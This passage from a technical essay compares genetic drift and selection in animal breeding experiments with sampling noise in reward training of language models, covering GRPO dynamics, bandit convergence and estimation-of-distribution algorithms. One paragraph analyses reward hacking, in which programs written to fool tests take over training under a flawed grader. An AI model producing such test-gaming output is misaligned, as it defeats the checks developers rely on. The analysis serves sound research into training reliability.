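Selection can also determine a trait without determining every gene behind it. *Genome-Wide Effects of Long-Term Divergent Selection* studied chickens from lines bred for high and low body weight, with an effective population size of about 35. It calculates that even the weakest of the previously identified genetic regions had an Ne·s of 6.6, and in simulations the favoured variant at that strength always became fixed. Many other genes have smaller effects, and a balance of selection and drift will have determined which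 of their variants became fixed. Selection therefore produced the birds' weight, though part of the genetic basis was probably due to chance. For the same reason, two chatbots could become equally polite in different ways.

### The farm-fox dispute

In the late 1950s the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred from the animals that reacted least fearfully when somebody put a hand into the cage. By the usual account, ten generations produced foxes that craved human attention, and some of them also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, like many dogs. Belyaev had selected only for behaviour, so the other traits seemed to have come along with tameness, which would make this one of the best-known cases of hitchhiking.

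*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the Siberian foxes to farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s. The Canadian animals were already unusually friendly, some had floppy ears, and the breeders had deliberately selected for white patches. The Siberian selection for tameness therefore did not create these traits.

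Selection for tameness could still have made these traits more common. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Ears that stayed floppy unusually long were rare in both groups, at 0.23 and 0.17 per cent. Lord and colleagues reply that chance alone could explain even large differences, because the foxes had passed through at least three founding events and their effective population was small. If tameness and white patches were linked, the tamer foxes within the selected population should have had white patches more often, but Lord and colleagues found no evidence that they did.

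Other researchers thought this went too far. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but considers the criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive, and Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also criticises the evaluation. The Siberian foxes' genetic diversity also weakens the appeal to drift. They are among the most genetically diverse captive fox populations, probably because of careful pedigree records and planned breeding.

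The experiment cannot settle the question, because it compared one selected population with one unselected population. Examining more foxes would make the figures of 12 and 1 per cent more precise, but drift affects whole populations, so it would still be a single comparison. If Belyaev had kept six selected lines and white patches had spread in all of them, chance would be a poor explanation. Likewise, ten thousand test prompts can show very accurately how often one chatbot uses a phrase, but they are still a single observation of what its training tends to produce.

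### How biologists tell selection from drift

Drift has no preferred direction, so it is unlikely to raise a trait in every replicate. Falconer wanted six replicates partly to study traits that nobody had selected for. If the heavy mice in a single line differ from the light ones in another trait, the difference may be accidental, but Falconer considered the same difference in all six replicates firm evidence that the trait is physiologically connected with weight.

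Control lines show what happens without selection. *Whole-Genome Resequencing of Experimental Populations Reveals Polygenic Basis of Egg-Size Variation* describes nine fly populations from one stock. The researchers bred three for large eggs and three for small eggs, and picked equal numbers of eggs at random for the three controls. Random picking removes the connection between egg size and survival but leaves the rest of the procedure in place. The average egg volume ended at 12.1 thousandths of a cubic millimetre in the large-egg populations, 8.7 in the small-egg populations and 10.0 in the controls.

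Fertility, litter size and the survival of young all declined in Falconer's unselected control lines. The lines bred for high weight did only slightly worse than the controls, so selection did not cause most of their decline. The lines bred for low weight were about half as productive as the controls, probably because of selection.

A biologist can also check whether a change is larger than drift could produce, but this requires an estimate of the effective population size, Ne. *Selection for long and short sleep duration in Drosophila melanogaster* estimated Ne at 42.5 from 12 generations of change in control populations, then simulated drift 10,000 times for each starting allele frequency to see how far populations could diverge. Estimating Ne from the selected populations would have been partly circular. *Evaluating genetic drift in time-series evolutionary analysis* (Nené, Mustonen and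 Illingworth, 2016) found in simulated data that selection adds to the changes in allele frequency and so makes a population look smaller than it is.

Russell Lande's test of 1976 works out how small a population would have to be for drift to explain the change. Over t generations, drift alters the average of a trait with a variance of h²σ²t/Ne, where h² is the heritability and σ is the trait's standard deviation among individuals. An observed change of z is about the most that drift would plausibly produce when the effective size is

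Ne* = 1.96² × h²σ²t / z².

Suppose the farmer's chickens, with a heritability of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 250 grams, gained 300 grams in ten generations. Ne* is then about 8, so drift is an unlikely explanation if the flock's effective size was 20.

Whether a test rules out drift can depend on the effective population size assumed. *Negative frequency‐dependent selection maintains shell banding polymorphisms in two marine snails* compared yearly changes in banding with the range expected under drift. Drift could not account for the changes at the best estimate of effective population size, 600, but it could account for one of them at the lowest plausible value, 394.

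Ronald Fisher and E. B. Ford argued in 1947 that gene frequencies in the scarlet tiger moth fluctuated too much for drift to explain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Sewall Wright replied that they had no population sizes for the crucial years, when the moths might have been scarce. He added that fluctuating selection could have produced the same pattern, so ruling out drift would not show that selection was steady.

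The Qst–Fst comparison uses neutral genes as the baseline instead. Fst is the share of the variation in neutral genes that lies between populations rather than within them, and Qst is the corresponding share for the heritable variation in a trait. Drift affects both in the same way. A Qst well above Fst suggests that selection favoured different values of the trait in different populations, while a Qst well below Fst suggests that it favoured the same value everywhere. A developer could make a similar comparison by measuring how much replicate runs differ in dozens of habits that the reward should not affect, such as a preference for "big" over "large". However, it is hard to know whether those habits are neutral.

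Drift should also make small populations differ from one another more than large ones do. Maxime Lamotte found this pattern in land snails in 1959 and took it as evidence of drift, although selection was also acting on the snails. In model training, if drift causes the early spread between runs, quadrupling the number of independent rollouts per update should roughly halve it.

### A worked example with eight training runs

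Suppose the polite chatbot opens 30 per cent of its replies with "What a lovely question" before reward training, and a developer trains it eight times with different seeds. After a few hundred updates, the phrase has become more common in all eight runs. Under drift, a small rise and a small fall are about equally likely, so the chance that all eight runs move in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008 (a two-sided sign test). Drift is therefore an unlikely explanation. If the phrase had risen in seven runs and fallen in one, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.07, which is much weaker evidence against drift.

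The even odds no longer hold once the changes are large. If the developer trains until the phrase has either taken over or vanished, a neutral phrase should take over in about 30 per cent of runs, because its chance of fixation equals its starting frequency.

Drift therefore predicts fixation in two or three of the eight runs:

| Runs in which the phrase takes over | Chance of at least this many under drift |
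|---|---|
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 6 | 1% |
| 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.007% |

The phrase would also vanish from all eight runs by chance about 6 per cent of the time. A developer who applied the sign test to that result would get a p-value of 0.008 and wrongly conclude that the reward almost certainly discouraged the phrase.

Eight runs are also too few to detect weak selection. If the phrase has a borderline advantage, with Ns = 1, its chance of taking over rises from 30 to 52 per cent. It would take over in at least six of the eight runs only about 17 per cent of the time, so a developer who required six would usually miss the effect.

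Searching through many traits creates the opposite problem. If the developer measures 200 independent neutral habits, one or two of them should move in the same direction in all eight runs by chance. The developer needs a fresh set of runs to confirm any habit found this way.

### Why parallel change is not enough

Even a convincing result in all eight runs shows only that something other than drift contributed. The phrase may have hitchhiked on politeness, or the grader may have scored the phrase itself higher. The learning algorithm may also have a bias that makes certain outputs more common whatever the reward is. Runs that differ only in seed share the same starting model, grader and algorithm, so any of these causes could have the same effect in every run.

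Runs with random rewards can isolate a bias in the algorithm, just as eggs picked at random served as a control for egg size. The developer could shuffle the grader's scores among the rollouts for each prompt, which keeps the same scores but removes their connection to what the model wrote. If a phrase still becomes more common in run after run, the reward cannot be the cause. This control is needed because some experiments with random rewards, described in a later section, have changed models systematically.

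To find out whether the grader favours the phrase, the developer can have it score the same replies with and without the phrase. The expected results differ for each explanation:

| Explanation for the phrase | Runs with the real reward | Runs with shuffled rewards | Same replies graded with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Rises in some, falls in others | Rises in some, falls in others | No difference |
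| Hitchhiking on politeness | Rises in nearly all | Rises in some, falls in others | No difference |
| Misdirected selection | Rises in nearly all | Rises in some, falls in others | Higher scores with the phrase |
| Bias in the algorithm | Rises in nearly all | Rises in nearly all | No difference |

Real runs will often combine several of these causes, so the size of the change matters as well as its direction. Suppose the phrase's final frequency has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in both a set of eight shuffled runs and a set of eight normal ones. A difference of at least 12 points between the two averages would then arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. However, the shuffled runs may exaggerate drift late in training. As a model masters the task in a normal run, its rollouts often start to receive identical scores, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce.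 A model trained on shuffled scores may never reach that stage, and so may keep drifting.

Hitchhiking requires a further precaution, because an accidental association in the starting model affects every run that begins from it. Falconer faced the same problem with six replicates from one strain of mice. The strain had bred without selection for 15 generations, largely to break up chance associations between genes, which made parallel changes in the replicates more informative. A developer could instead start the runs from several separately trained models. If the phrase is associated with politeness in only one of them, it should hitchhike only in the runs that start from that model.

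## Theory of reward-driven training as selection with sampling noise

Developers can use replicate runs to discover after training that a habit arose by chance, but not to predict how many rollouts, or how accurate a grader, would prevent it. Several recent papers approach this question by reducing reinforcement learning to a single prompt with a few possible answers, a case simple enough to analyse with equations like Kimura's.

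### One prompt with good and bad answers

For a group of G rollouts, GRPO converts each rollout's reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two rollouts out of eight pass and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each pass then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. The update changes the model's weights by

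η × the group's average of (A × the gradient of the rollout's log-probability),

where η is the learning rate.

*Rate or Fate?* derives the average effect of this update when every answer is either good or bad. Let p be the probability of a bad answer, and suppose training can adjust only the log-odds L = ln(p/(1 − p)). When L increases by a small amount δ, the log-probability of a bad answer rises by (1 − p)δ and that of a good answer falls by pδ.

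The grader passes some share of the good answers (its true-positive rate) and some share of the bad ones (its false-positive rate). The difference between the two is Youden's index, J. On average, a good answer earns J more reward than a bad one, so its advantage is J/σ higher, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Weighting each kind of answer by how often it occurs gives the average change in L per update:

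η × [p × A(bad) × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × A(good) × p] = −η(J/σ)p(1 − p).

A small change in L changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The share of bad answers therefore changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²,

with time counted in updates.

A useful gene with frequency p spreads at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). Under GRPO, a good answer with probability p spreads at a rate proportional to the square of p(1 − p), because a rare answer seldom appears in the rollouts and a given step in log-odds changes a small probability very little. A good answer that the model gives 1 per cent of the time therefore spreads about a hundred times more slowly than an equally rare gene with a comparable advantage. Training with an accurate grader is fastest when the model succeeds about half the time.

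### How the grader's errors affect the outcome

The sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, bad answers decline towards extinction as long as the model gives some good answers at the start, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. At J = 0, the share of bad answers has no average tendency to rise or fall. For example, a grader that passes 70 per cent of both good and bad answers has a J of zero, so selection favours neither. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) had already derived the same quantity, written as one minus the sum of the two error rates, as the factor by which a faulty grader shrinks the learning signal.

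*Rate or Fate?* summarises the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that the grader's errors slow training down but do not change where it ends. Equation 9, which gives the slowdown, seems to be inverted. It makes the speed with a noisy grader, relative to a perfect one, proportional to 1/J, so a worse grader would speed training up. The law above makes the relative speed proportional to J, which fits the paper's own example, where training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps.

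Even the corrected version understates the slowdown late in training, because σ also differs between the two graders. Suppose a grader fails a quarter of the good answers and passes a quarter of the bad ones, so that J = 0.5. Compared with training on an error-free grader, training runs at half the speed when half the answers are bad, a third when a tenth are bad, and about a ninth when one in a hundred is bad. At that last point, nearly all the variation in reward comes from good answers that the grader has wrongly failed. In the long run, the share of bad answers falls as 1/t² if the grader never fails a good answer, and as 1/t if it sometimes does.

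The "rate, not fate" result also depends on the grader passing all kinds of bad answers at the same rate. Suppose that it passes 80 per cent of correct programs, 10 per cent of ordinary faulty ones and 95 per cent of programs written to fool the tests, and that 1 per cent of the faulty programs are initially of this last kind. J starts at about 0.69, and correct programs spread. But the programs that fool the tests pass more often than correct ones do, so they take over if training continues long enough. This is misdirected selection, and it can happen even when J starts high. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a game-theoretic model of training on human judgements, in which training produces aligned behaviour under ideal conditions but rewards misaligned behaviour if the human judge is biased.

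Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. In *Rate or Fate?* the penalty pulls the log-odds back towards their starting value. When J is above zero, the bad answers then settle at a reduced level instead of vanishing. When J = 0, the model returns to its original mixture, so the penalty limits drift as well as selection.

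### Noise from finite groups

The law for p describes an average update. In an actual update, the share of bad answers among the G rollouts has a variance of p(1 − p)/G, as in one generation of a Wright–Fisher population of size G. *Rate or Fate?* therefore describes the effect of finite groups as genetic drift.

Training resembles genetic drift more closely in how it samples answers than in how it updates on them. *Rate or Fate?* adds Wright–Fisher noise directly to the probabilities, but in its own update rule the sample changes the log-odds. The resulting noise in the probability p has an extra factor of p(1 − p), so it fades faster near 0 and 1 than genetic drift does. A neutral answer can therefore linger at a tiny probability instead of disappearing within a finite time, as a neutral gene does in a finite population.

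A useless grader does not reduce this noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a grader that scores by coin toss produces advantages as large as a perfect grader's. The updates then have their usual size but no consistent direction.

*Rate or Fate?* does not calculate how often noise defeats a weak signal. The following estimate is the present author's own approximation, which assumes small steps and holds σ constant. Each update changes the log-odds of a bad answer by −η(J/σ)p(1 − p) on average. With a weak signal, the variance of the change is about η²p(1 − p)/G, because the advantages have a variance of one and the update averages G of them. The factor p(1 − p) cancels from the ratio of mean to variance, as it does in the derivation of Kimura's formula. The chance that noise ever carries the log-odds a distance h in the wrong direction then falls exponentially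 with h:

chance ≈ exp(−2GJh/(ησ)).

With η = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and h = 1, which corresponds to bad answers rising from 50 to 73 per cent, the formula gives:

| J | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | practically zero |
| 0.03 | 15% | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 53% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 94% | 60% |

The quantity GJ/(ησ) corresponds to Ns in genetics. Since η is in the denominator, halving the learning rate protects against drift as much as doubling the group does, though training then takes longer. Here η measures how strongly a rollout moves the log-odds, not the learning-rate setting of a real optimiser. The figures also depend on details of the model. If good and bad answers each have their own adjustable parameter, every step in log-odds doubles, and the 53 per cent becomes 73 per cent.

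A setback of this size may be temporary, because a positive J still favours recovery. Larger setbacks are less likely but much harder to reverse. With J = 0.01 and groups of eight, bad answers have about a 5 per cent chance of ever rising from 50 to 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, only one group in thirteen contains a good answer.

The same calculation applies to any division of the answers into two kinds. For the polite chatbot, J could be the difference in pass rate between replies with and without "What a lovely question". If the pass rate is one percentage point higher for replies with the phrase, J is 0.01, whether the grader rewards the phrase itself or the phrase merely accompanies politeness.

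### What a group can and cannot compare

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an exact result for finite groups, without assuming small steps. If k of the G rollouts pass, the update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the average gradient of the passes minus that of the failures. For a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one passes, and zero when all pass or all fail.

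With a reliable grader, the share of these silent groups is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this share is under 1 per cent when half the answers are bad, 43 per cent when a tenth are bad and 92 per cent when one in a hundred is. Small groups also weaken the average update, by a fraction of about 1/(8Gp(1 − p)). Keeping this loss to a tenth takes about 5 rollouts per group for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 14 for one it solves nine times in ten.

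Comparing passes with failures removes some sampling noise. Suppose the chatbot normally uses the phrase in half its replies, but in one group of eight the phrase happens to appear in three of the four passes and three of the four failures. GRPO would not change how often the chatbot uses the phrase, because it is equally common in both. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, trains the chatbot to imitate only the passes. It would make the phrase more common, because three quarters of the passes contain it.

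*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) calls such accompanying features "passenger actions". It explains that GRPO can suppress a passenger that is more common in failed rollouts, while rejection fine-tuning copies whatever the successful rollouts contain. GRPO does not suppress the phrase if it is more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones by chance, or if it is actually associated with politeness.

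### Broad dispositions and narrow habits

So far G has meant the number of rollouts for one prompt, but a real update combines many prompts. If an update uses 128 prompts with eight rollouts each, a disposition such as politeness can vary in the replies to all of them, so 1,024 rollouts provide evidence about whether it earns more reward. For a habit that appears only in answers to one question about tax returns, only eight rollouts provide that evidence.

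If half the replies show a trait and half of all replies pass, the measured difference in pass rate has a standard deviation from sampling noise alone of about 35 percentage points with eight rollouts and about 3 with 1,024. Suppose one update can move the narrow habit as far as the broad disposition, and each has a true advantage of 0.1 percentage points. By the formula above, the chance of a setback of h = 1 is 94 per cent for the habit and 0.03 per cent for the disposition. Sampling noise should therefore decide the outcome for many narrow habits, but it can rarely overcome even slight selection on a broad disposition.

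In practice, the narrow habit may move much less, because its prompt supplies only 1/128 of the average gradient and may appear only a few times in the whole run. It would then stay near its starting frequency because training has little effect on it. For the broad disposition, if the grader makes the same mistake on many prompts, there are fewer independent rollouts than the total number of rollouts. Replies to a prompt also provide evidence about the disposition only if they differ in it. If the chatbot is polite in every reply to a prompt, those replies provide no evidence about politeness, however many there are.

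### Competition among equally good answers

Published theories disagree about the common case where a grader accepts several answers equally. Suppose the chatbot is rude half the time, and 60 per cent of its polite replies use opening A while the other 40 per cent use opening B. The grader rewards polite replies equally whichever opening they use, and gives rude replies no reward.

*Rate or Fate?* predicts that A will win because it was more common at the start. In its model, each answer has an adjustable number called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Each rewarded appearance of A or B raises that answer's logit by the same amount, but A appears more often, so its logit rises faster and A becomes still more common. By the paper's equations, A's share of the polite replies rises from 60 to about 83 per cent by the time rude replies have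 fallen to 1 per cent, and to 93 per cent by the time they reach 0.1 per cent. These figures do not depend on J, so a noisy grader delays the loss of variety but does not reduce it.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find instead that GRPO favours neither A nor B. The average update leaves their ratio at 60 to 40, but random variation between batches moves it up and down until only one or a few correct answers remain. If A and B are neutral in this sense, A should take over about 60 per cent of the time, like a neutral gene variant with that starting frequency.

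The papers disagree because they assume different kinds of gradient. *Rate or Fate?* uses the plain gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the natural gradient, which measures it by how much the output probabilities change. In this model, the natural gradient divides each answer's update by the answer's probability. A still appears more often than B, but each appearance raises its logit by proportionally less, so the two logits rise equally. *Rate or Fate?* also obtains the natural-gradient equation when a penalty limits how far each update can move the model from its current output probabilities. The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics but differ on which gradient better describes training.

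Neutrality also depends on the algorithm. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar calculate that STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, favours the most common correct solution even under their assumptions. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tends to make the accepted answers equally common.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyze sampling noise together with the plain gradient. They study several equally good answers and one bad one, using a simplified GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. They prove that, without a KL penalty and with a small enough learning rate, the model ends up giving a single good answer with probability 1, but the theorem does not identify which one. Sampling noise first separates answers that start out equally likely, and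 the gap then widens because more common answers have an advantage.

This result is compatible with *Rate or Fate?*, whose prediction describes the average and excludes exact ties. Chance matters most when no answer has a clear lead at the start. A rough calculation by the present author, using the plain gradient, groups of eight and η = 0.5, suggests that opening A would win about 95 per cent of the time if it started with a 60 per cent share, but only about 56 per cent if it started with 51 per cent. The calculation assumes that about half the replies stay rude while the contest is close.

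A KL penalty changes the outcome. Dang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, keeps the good answers in their original proportions when the penalty is added. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, show how variety can still decline. In their model, the developer draws a sample from the starting model and rewards the correct answers. If the sample contains every correct answer, all of them become more probable by the same factor. More common answers gain more in absolute terms, which Gai and colleagues call reinforcement bias, but the ratios between correct answers stay the same. A correct answer missing from the sample gets no reward and becomes less probable relative to those that were sampled. In a sample of 100, an answer with a probability of 1 per cent is missing 37 per cent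 of the time, while one with a probability of 5 per cent is missing less than 1 per cent of the time.

Replicate runs could show whether neutral drift or the plain gradient better describes a given training method. If opening A starts with a 60 per cent share, its chance of winning all of eight runs is less than 2 per cent under neutral drift. Under the plain gradient, the chance is about 65 per cent if A wins each run 95 per cent of the time. An unrewarded preference in the starting model can therefore lead to the same outcome in run after run.

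### Algorithms that commit too early

An algorithm can also settle on an answer that is worse than the alternatives. Theorists study this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward of the action it chose. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) showed that a natural-gradient learner with two actions can have a positive probability of choosing the worse one forever. Each choice raises that action's probability, even when the action is poor, so choosing the worse action early by chance makes the learner more likely to choose it again.

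*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) extended this result to any number of actions and introduced the committal rate. An action's committal rate is the largest exponent α for which, if the learner chose that action at every step t, the total probability of all the other actions would shrink at least as fast as 1/tᵅ. The learner is certain to find the best action only if this rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

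The threshold exists because an action whose probability shrinks too fast may never be tried again. Suppose the other actions have a total probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. The chance of avoiding them for n steps is then 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero as n grows, so the learner is certain to try one of them eventually. If their total probability is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the chance of avoiding them forever is one half.

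Softmax policy gradient, the plain gradient with respect to the logits, has a committal rate of exactly 1. As one action approaches certainty, choosing it again changes its logit less and less. The natural gradient keeps raising the logit by at least a fixed amount each time, so the other actions' probability shrinks exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. The natural gradient converges much faster than softmax policy gradient with exact gradients, but with sampled actions it can lock onto any action.

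Mei and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of learners that have no outside information about which actions are good. Such a learner can be certain of reaching the best action, or it can have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. They suggest that this is why popular methods derived from the natural gradient, such as PPO (the predecessor of GRPO), are sensitive to the random seed. They propose running a fast algorithm several times and keeping the best result. If each run independently has a 30 per cent chance of failing, four runs will all fail less than 1 per cent of the time.

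Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, also helps. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that a baseline equal to the policy's expected reward lets even the natural gradient reach the best action, mainly by making its updates less aggressive. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the advantages in a group sum to zero. If all eight answers in a group are identical, their updates cancel, even if the grader scores them differently. In these simple models, GRPO cannot converge on an answer merely by sampling it repeatedly, but it can stall when one answer becomes so common that alternatives hardly ever appear.

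Mei and colleagues assumed that a given action always earns the same reward, and left noisy rewards as an open problem. *Small steps no more* (2025) proved that softmax policy gradient still reaches the best action with probability 1 when rewards are noisy, at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. The theorem concerns unlimited training, so although it seems to rule out the fixation of a worse answer by chance, a learner can still spend a very long time on the wrong action before it recovers.

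Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, worked out how small the learning rate must be to avoid such delays. With two actions, a rate slightly below Δ, the difference in their average rewards, is small enough. This agrees with the formula for log-odds above, in which noise becomes dangerous once η is large compared with the signal. With more actions, the rate may have to be as small as Δ². If Δ is 0.1, the largest safe rate is roughly 0.1 with two actions, but may be roughly 0.01 with more.

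The difficult case has two nearly equal good actions and many poor ones. As the learner abandons the poor actions, both good ones become more common, and whichever is ahead gains faster. Unless the learning rate is very small, the learner "picks a winner" between them at random. Once the poor actions are gone, only the small difference Δ between the good ones can reverse a wrong choice, and by then the better action is rare. The advantage of being common, which decides between equally good actions, can therefore also keep a slightly worse action ahead for a very long time.

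Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves for ordinary step-by-step updates that a learning rate somewhat below Δ² is small enough, even if several actions tie for best. Since the danger is greatest early, Lattimore suggests starting with a low rate and raising it later, but leaves open when to raise it, because the learner does not know which action is best.

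### What one-prompt models leave out

A language model uses the same weights to produce all its answers to all prompts, rather than having a separate logit for each answer, so an update that favours one answer also changes others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies a simple case where each action has a list of features and the learner adjusts a weight for each feature. Softmax policy gradient still reaches the best action at any constant learning rate, but only if the features meet certain conditions. No comparable guarantee covers a large neural network.

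Shared weights also let training generalise between prompts. A good answer that never appears in one prompt's rollouts may become more likely through training on related prompts, whereas in a one-prompt model an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Generalisation can also spread a useless habit. If the weights that make the chatbot polite also make it use the phrase, rewarding politeness on one prompt can make the phrase more likely on another, even if none of the rewarded replies contained it. A one-prompt model cannot represent this form of hitchhiking.

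GRPO also normally includes clipping, which limits how much the algorithm can gain from changing a rollout's probability in one round of updates. *Rate or Fate?* calculates that, to first order, clipping does not affect the average motion when steps are small compared with the clipping limits. The calculation does not cover larger steps, for which experiments with random rewards, described in a later section, suggest that clipping can push a model in a consistent direction.

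## Theory and simulation of evolutionary search and population-based training

Mathematicians have analysed drift most precisely in estimation-of-distribution algorithms, a family of search methods that use no gradients. Such an algorithm searches for a high-scoring string of zeros and ones, which might encode the features of a design. For each position in the string, it stores the probability of drawing a 1. This probability is called the position's frequency and starts at one half. The algorithm draws some strings, scores them, and moves each frequency towards the values in the best ones. Reward training changes the probabilities of a model's answers in a similar way, but those probabilities depend on shared weights instead of being stored separately.

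*Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Krejca and Witt, 2018) describes the common versions of these algorithms. The compact genetic algorithm (cGA) draws two strings at each step and, at each position where they differ, moves that position's frequency by 1/K towards the fitter string's value. The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) draws a larger batch, keeps the μ best strings, and sets each position's frequency to the share of 1s among them. Population-based incremental learning (PBIL) moves each frequency only a fraction ρ of the way towards that share.

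If a bit has no effect on the score, the winner in the cGA is equally likely to have a 1 or a 0 at that position. The bit's frequency therefore drifts like that of a neutral gene until it reaches 0 or 1 and stays there.

Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, proved how long this takes, up to a constant factor:

| Algorithm | Settings | Steps until a neutral bit settles | Equivalent Wright–Fisher population |
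|---|---|---|---|
| cGA | Step size 1/K | Order K² | K²/2 |
| UMDA | μ strings kept | Order μ | μ |
| PBIL | μ strings kept, learning rate ρ | Order μ/ρ² | μ/ρ² |

When ρ is below 1, PBIL's frequency never reaches 0 or 1, but it comes so close that the algorithm draws the same value every time.

The last column comes from comparing the variance of the one-step change in a neutral frequency p. This variance is 2p(1 − p)/K² in the cGA, ρ²p(1 − p)/μ in PBIL, and p(1 − p)/N in the Wright–Fisher model. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Doerr and Dufay, 2022) shows that in all these algorithms, the expected value of p(1 − p) is multiplied by 1 − Σγᵢ² at each step, where γᵢ is the weight of the i-th best string in the update. The effective population size is therefore 1/Σγᵢ². A neutral bit whose frequency starts at one half takes about 1.39 times that many steps to settle,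 or about 6,900 steps for the cGA with K = 100.

Halving PBIL's learning rate makes neutral bits drift a quarter as fast, while doubling μ makes them drift half as fast. But halving the learning rate also halves the speed at which a useful value spreads, so selection becomes only twice as strong relative to drift. Halving the learning rate in the GRPO formula has the same effect.

Drift takes effect sooner when a position has more than two possible values. In *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables*, Ben Jedidia, Doerr and Krejca (2023) show that with r values it becomes significant about r times earlier. Each value starts at a frequency of 1/r, so a smaller drop eliminates it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with 20 equally good ways to open a reply should start losing some of them sooner than a chatbot with two.

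### The threshold for useful bits

Drift can also fix the wrong value of a bit that does affect the score. The simplest test function, OneMax, scores a string by its number of 1s. When two random strings differ at a given position, the other positions usually decide which string wins. In strings of 100 bits, the one with the 1 there wins only about 56 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. For strings of 10,000 bits the figure is 50.6 per cent.

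*Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift* (Florescu, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for the cGA near K = √n·log n, where n is the length of the string. All the frequencies move slowly but steadily towards 1 when K is well above this threshold, but drift carries some of them to 0 when K is well below it.

Kimura's formula explains roughly where this threshold comes from. The average change in a frequency, divided by the variance of the change, is about 1.13K/√n at the start. A frequency that begins at one half therefore ends at 0 with a probability of about

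1 / (1 + exp(1.13K/√n)).

For 100 bits, the formula predicts about 24 wrong bits with K = 10, 9 with K = 20, 1 with K = 40 and almost none with K = 80. The expected number of wrong bits stays below one only if K exceeds about 0.9·√n·ln n, which has the same form as the proven threshold. The formula somewhat overestimates the number of wrong bits, because each bit's influence on the result grows as the other bits settle.

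### When tolerating drift is faster

A wrong bit need not be permanent. Many versions keep every frequency between 1/n and 1 − 1/n, so the rarer value still turns up occasionally, and selection can make it common again. Florescu and colleagues explain that, with these limits, two choices of K are equally fast on OneMax, both taking on the order of n·log n steps. The algorithm makes no mistakes when K is a little above √n·log n, while with K as small as a multiple of log n it makes many but corrects them quickly. However, the proof for small populations covers UMDA, and only an informal argument extends it to the cGA.

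On a harder function, Dynamic BinVal, the search is much faster when it tolerates drift. Before each comparison, the function ranks the positions at random by importance. The winner is the string with a 1 at the most important position where the two differ. A single position therefore decides each comparison, and all the other frequencies move at random. Florescu and colleagues prove that avoiding drift requires K to be larger than order n, and that the search then takes more than order n² steps. With K of order log² n, many frequencies go to the wrong end, but the search still finds the best string in about n steps multiplied by a power of log n.

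This result overturned an earlier generalisation by Zheng and Doerr (2022), who wrote in *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* that they knew of no case in which such an algorithm was asymptotically faster with strong drift than without it. They also describe DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, a function that gives partial credit for a wrong pattern and on which drift severely slows UMDA. With a small population, UMDA's expected running time on this function grows at least exponentially with the population size, but with a large enough population UMDA solves it efficiently.

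Speed in these proofs means the time until the search first draws the best string. Drift does little harm on OneMax and Dynamic BinVal because every bit affects the score, so selection eventually corrects each mistake. Selection does not act on a neutral bit. With a small K, the bit's frequency swings from one extreme to the other more often, and its value when the developer stops the search is arbitrary.

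### Significance tests and restarts

An algorithm can avoid drift by recording which value won at each position and changing the frequency only when the record is statistically significant, rather than after every comparison. The frequency of a neutral bit then usually stays near one half.

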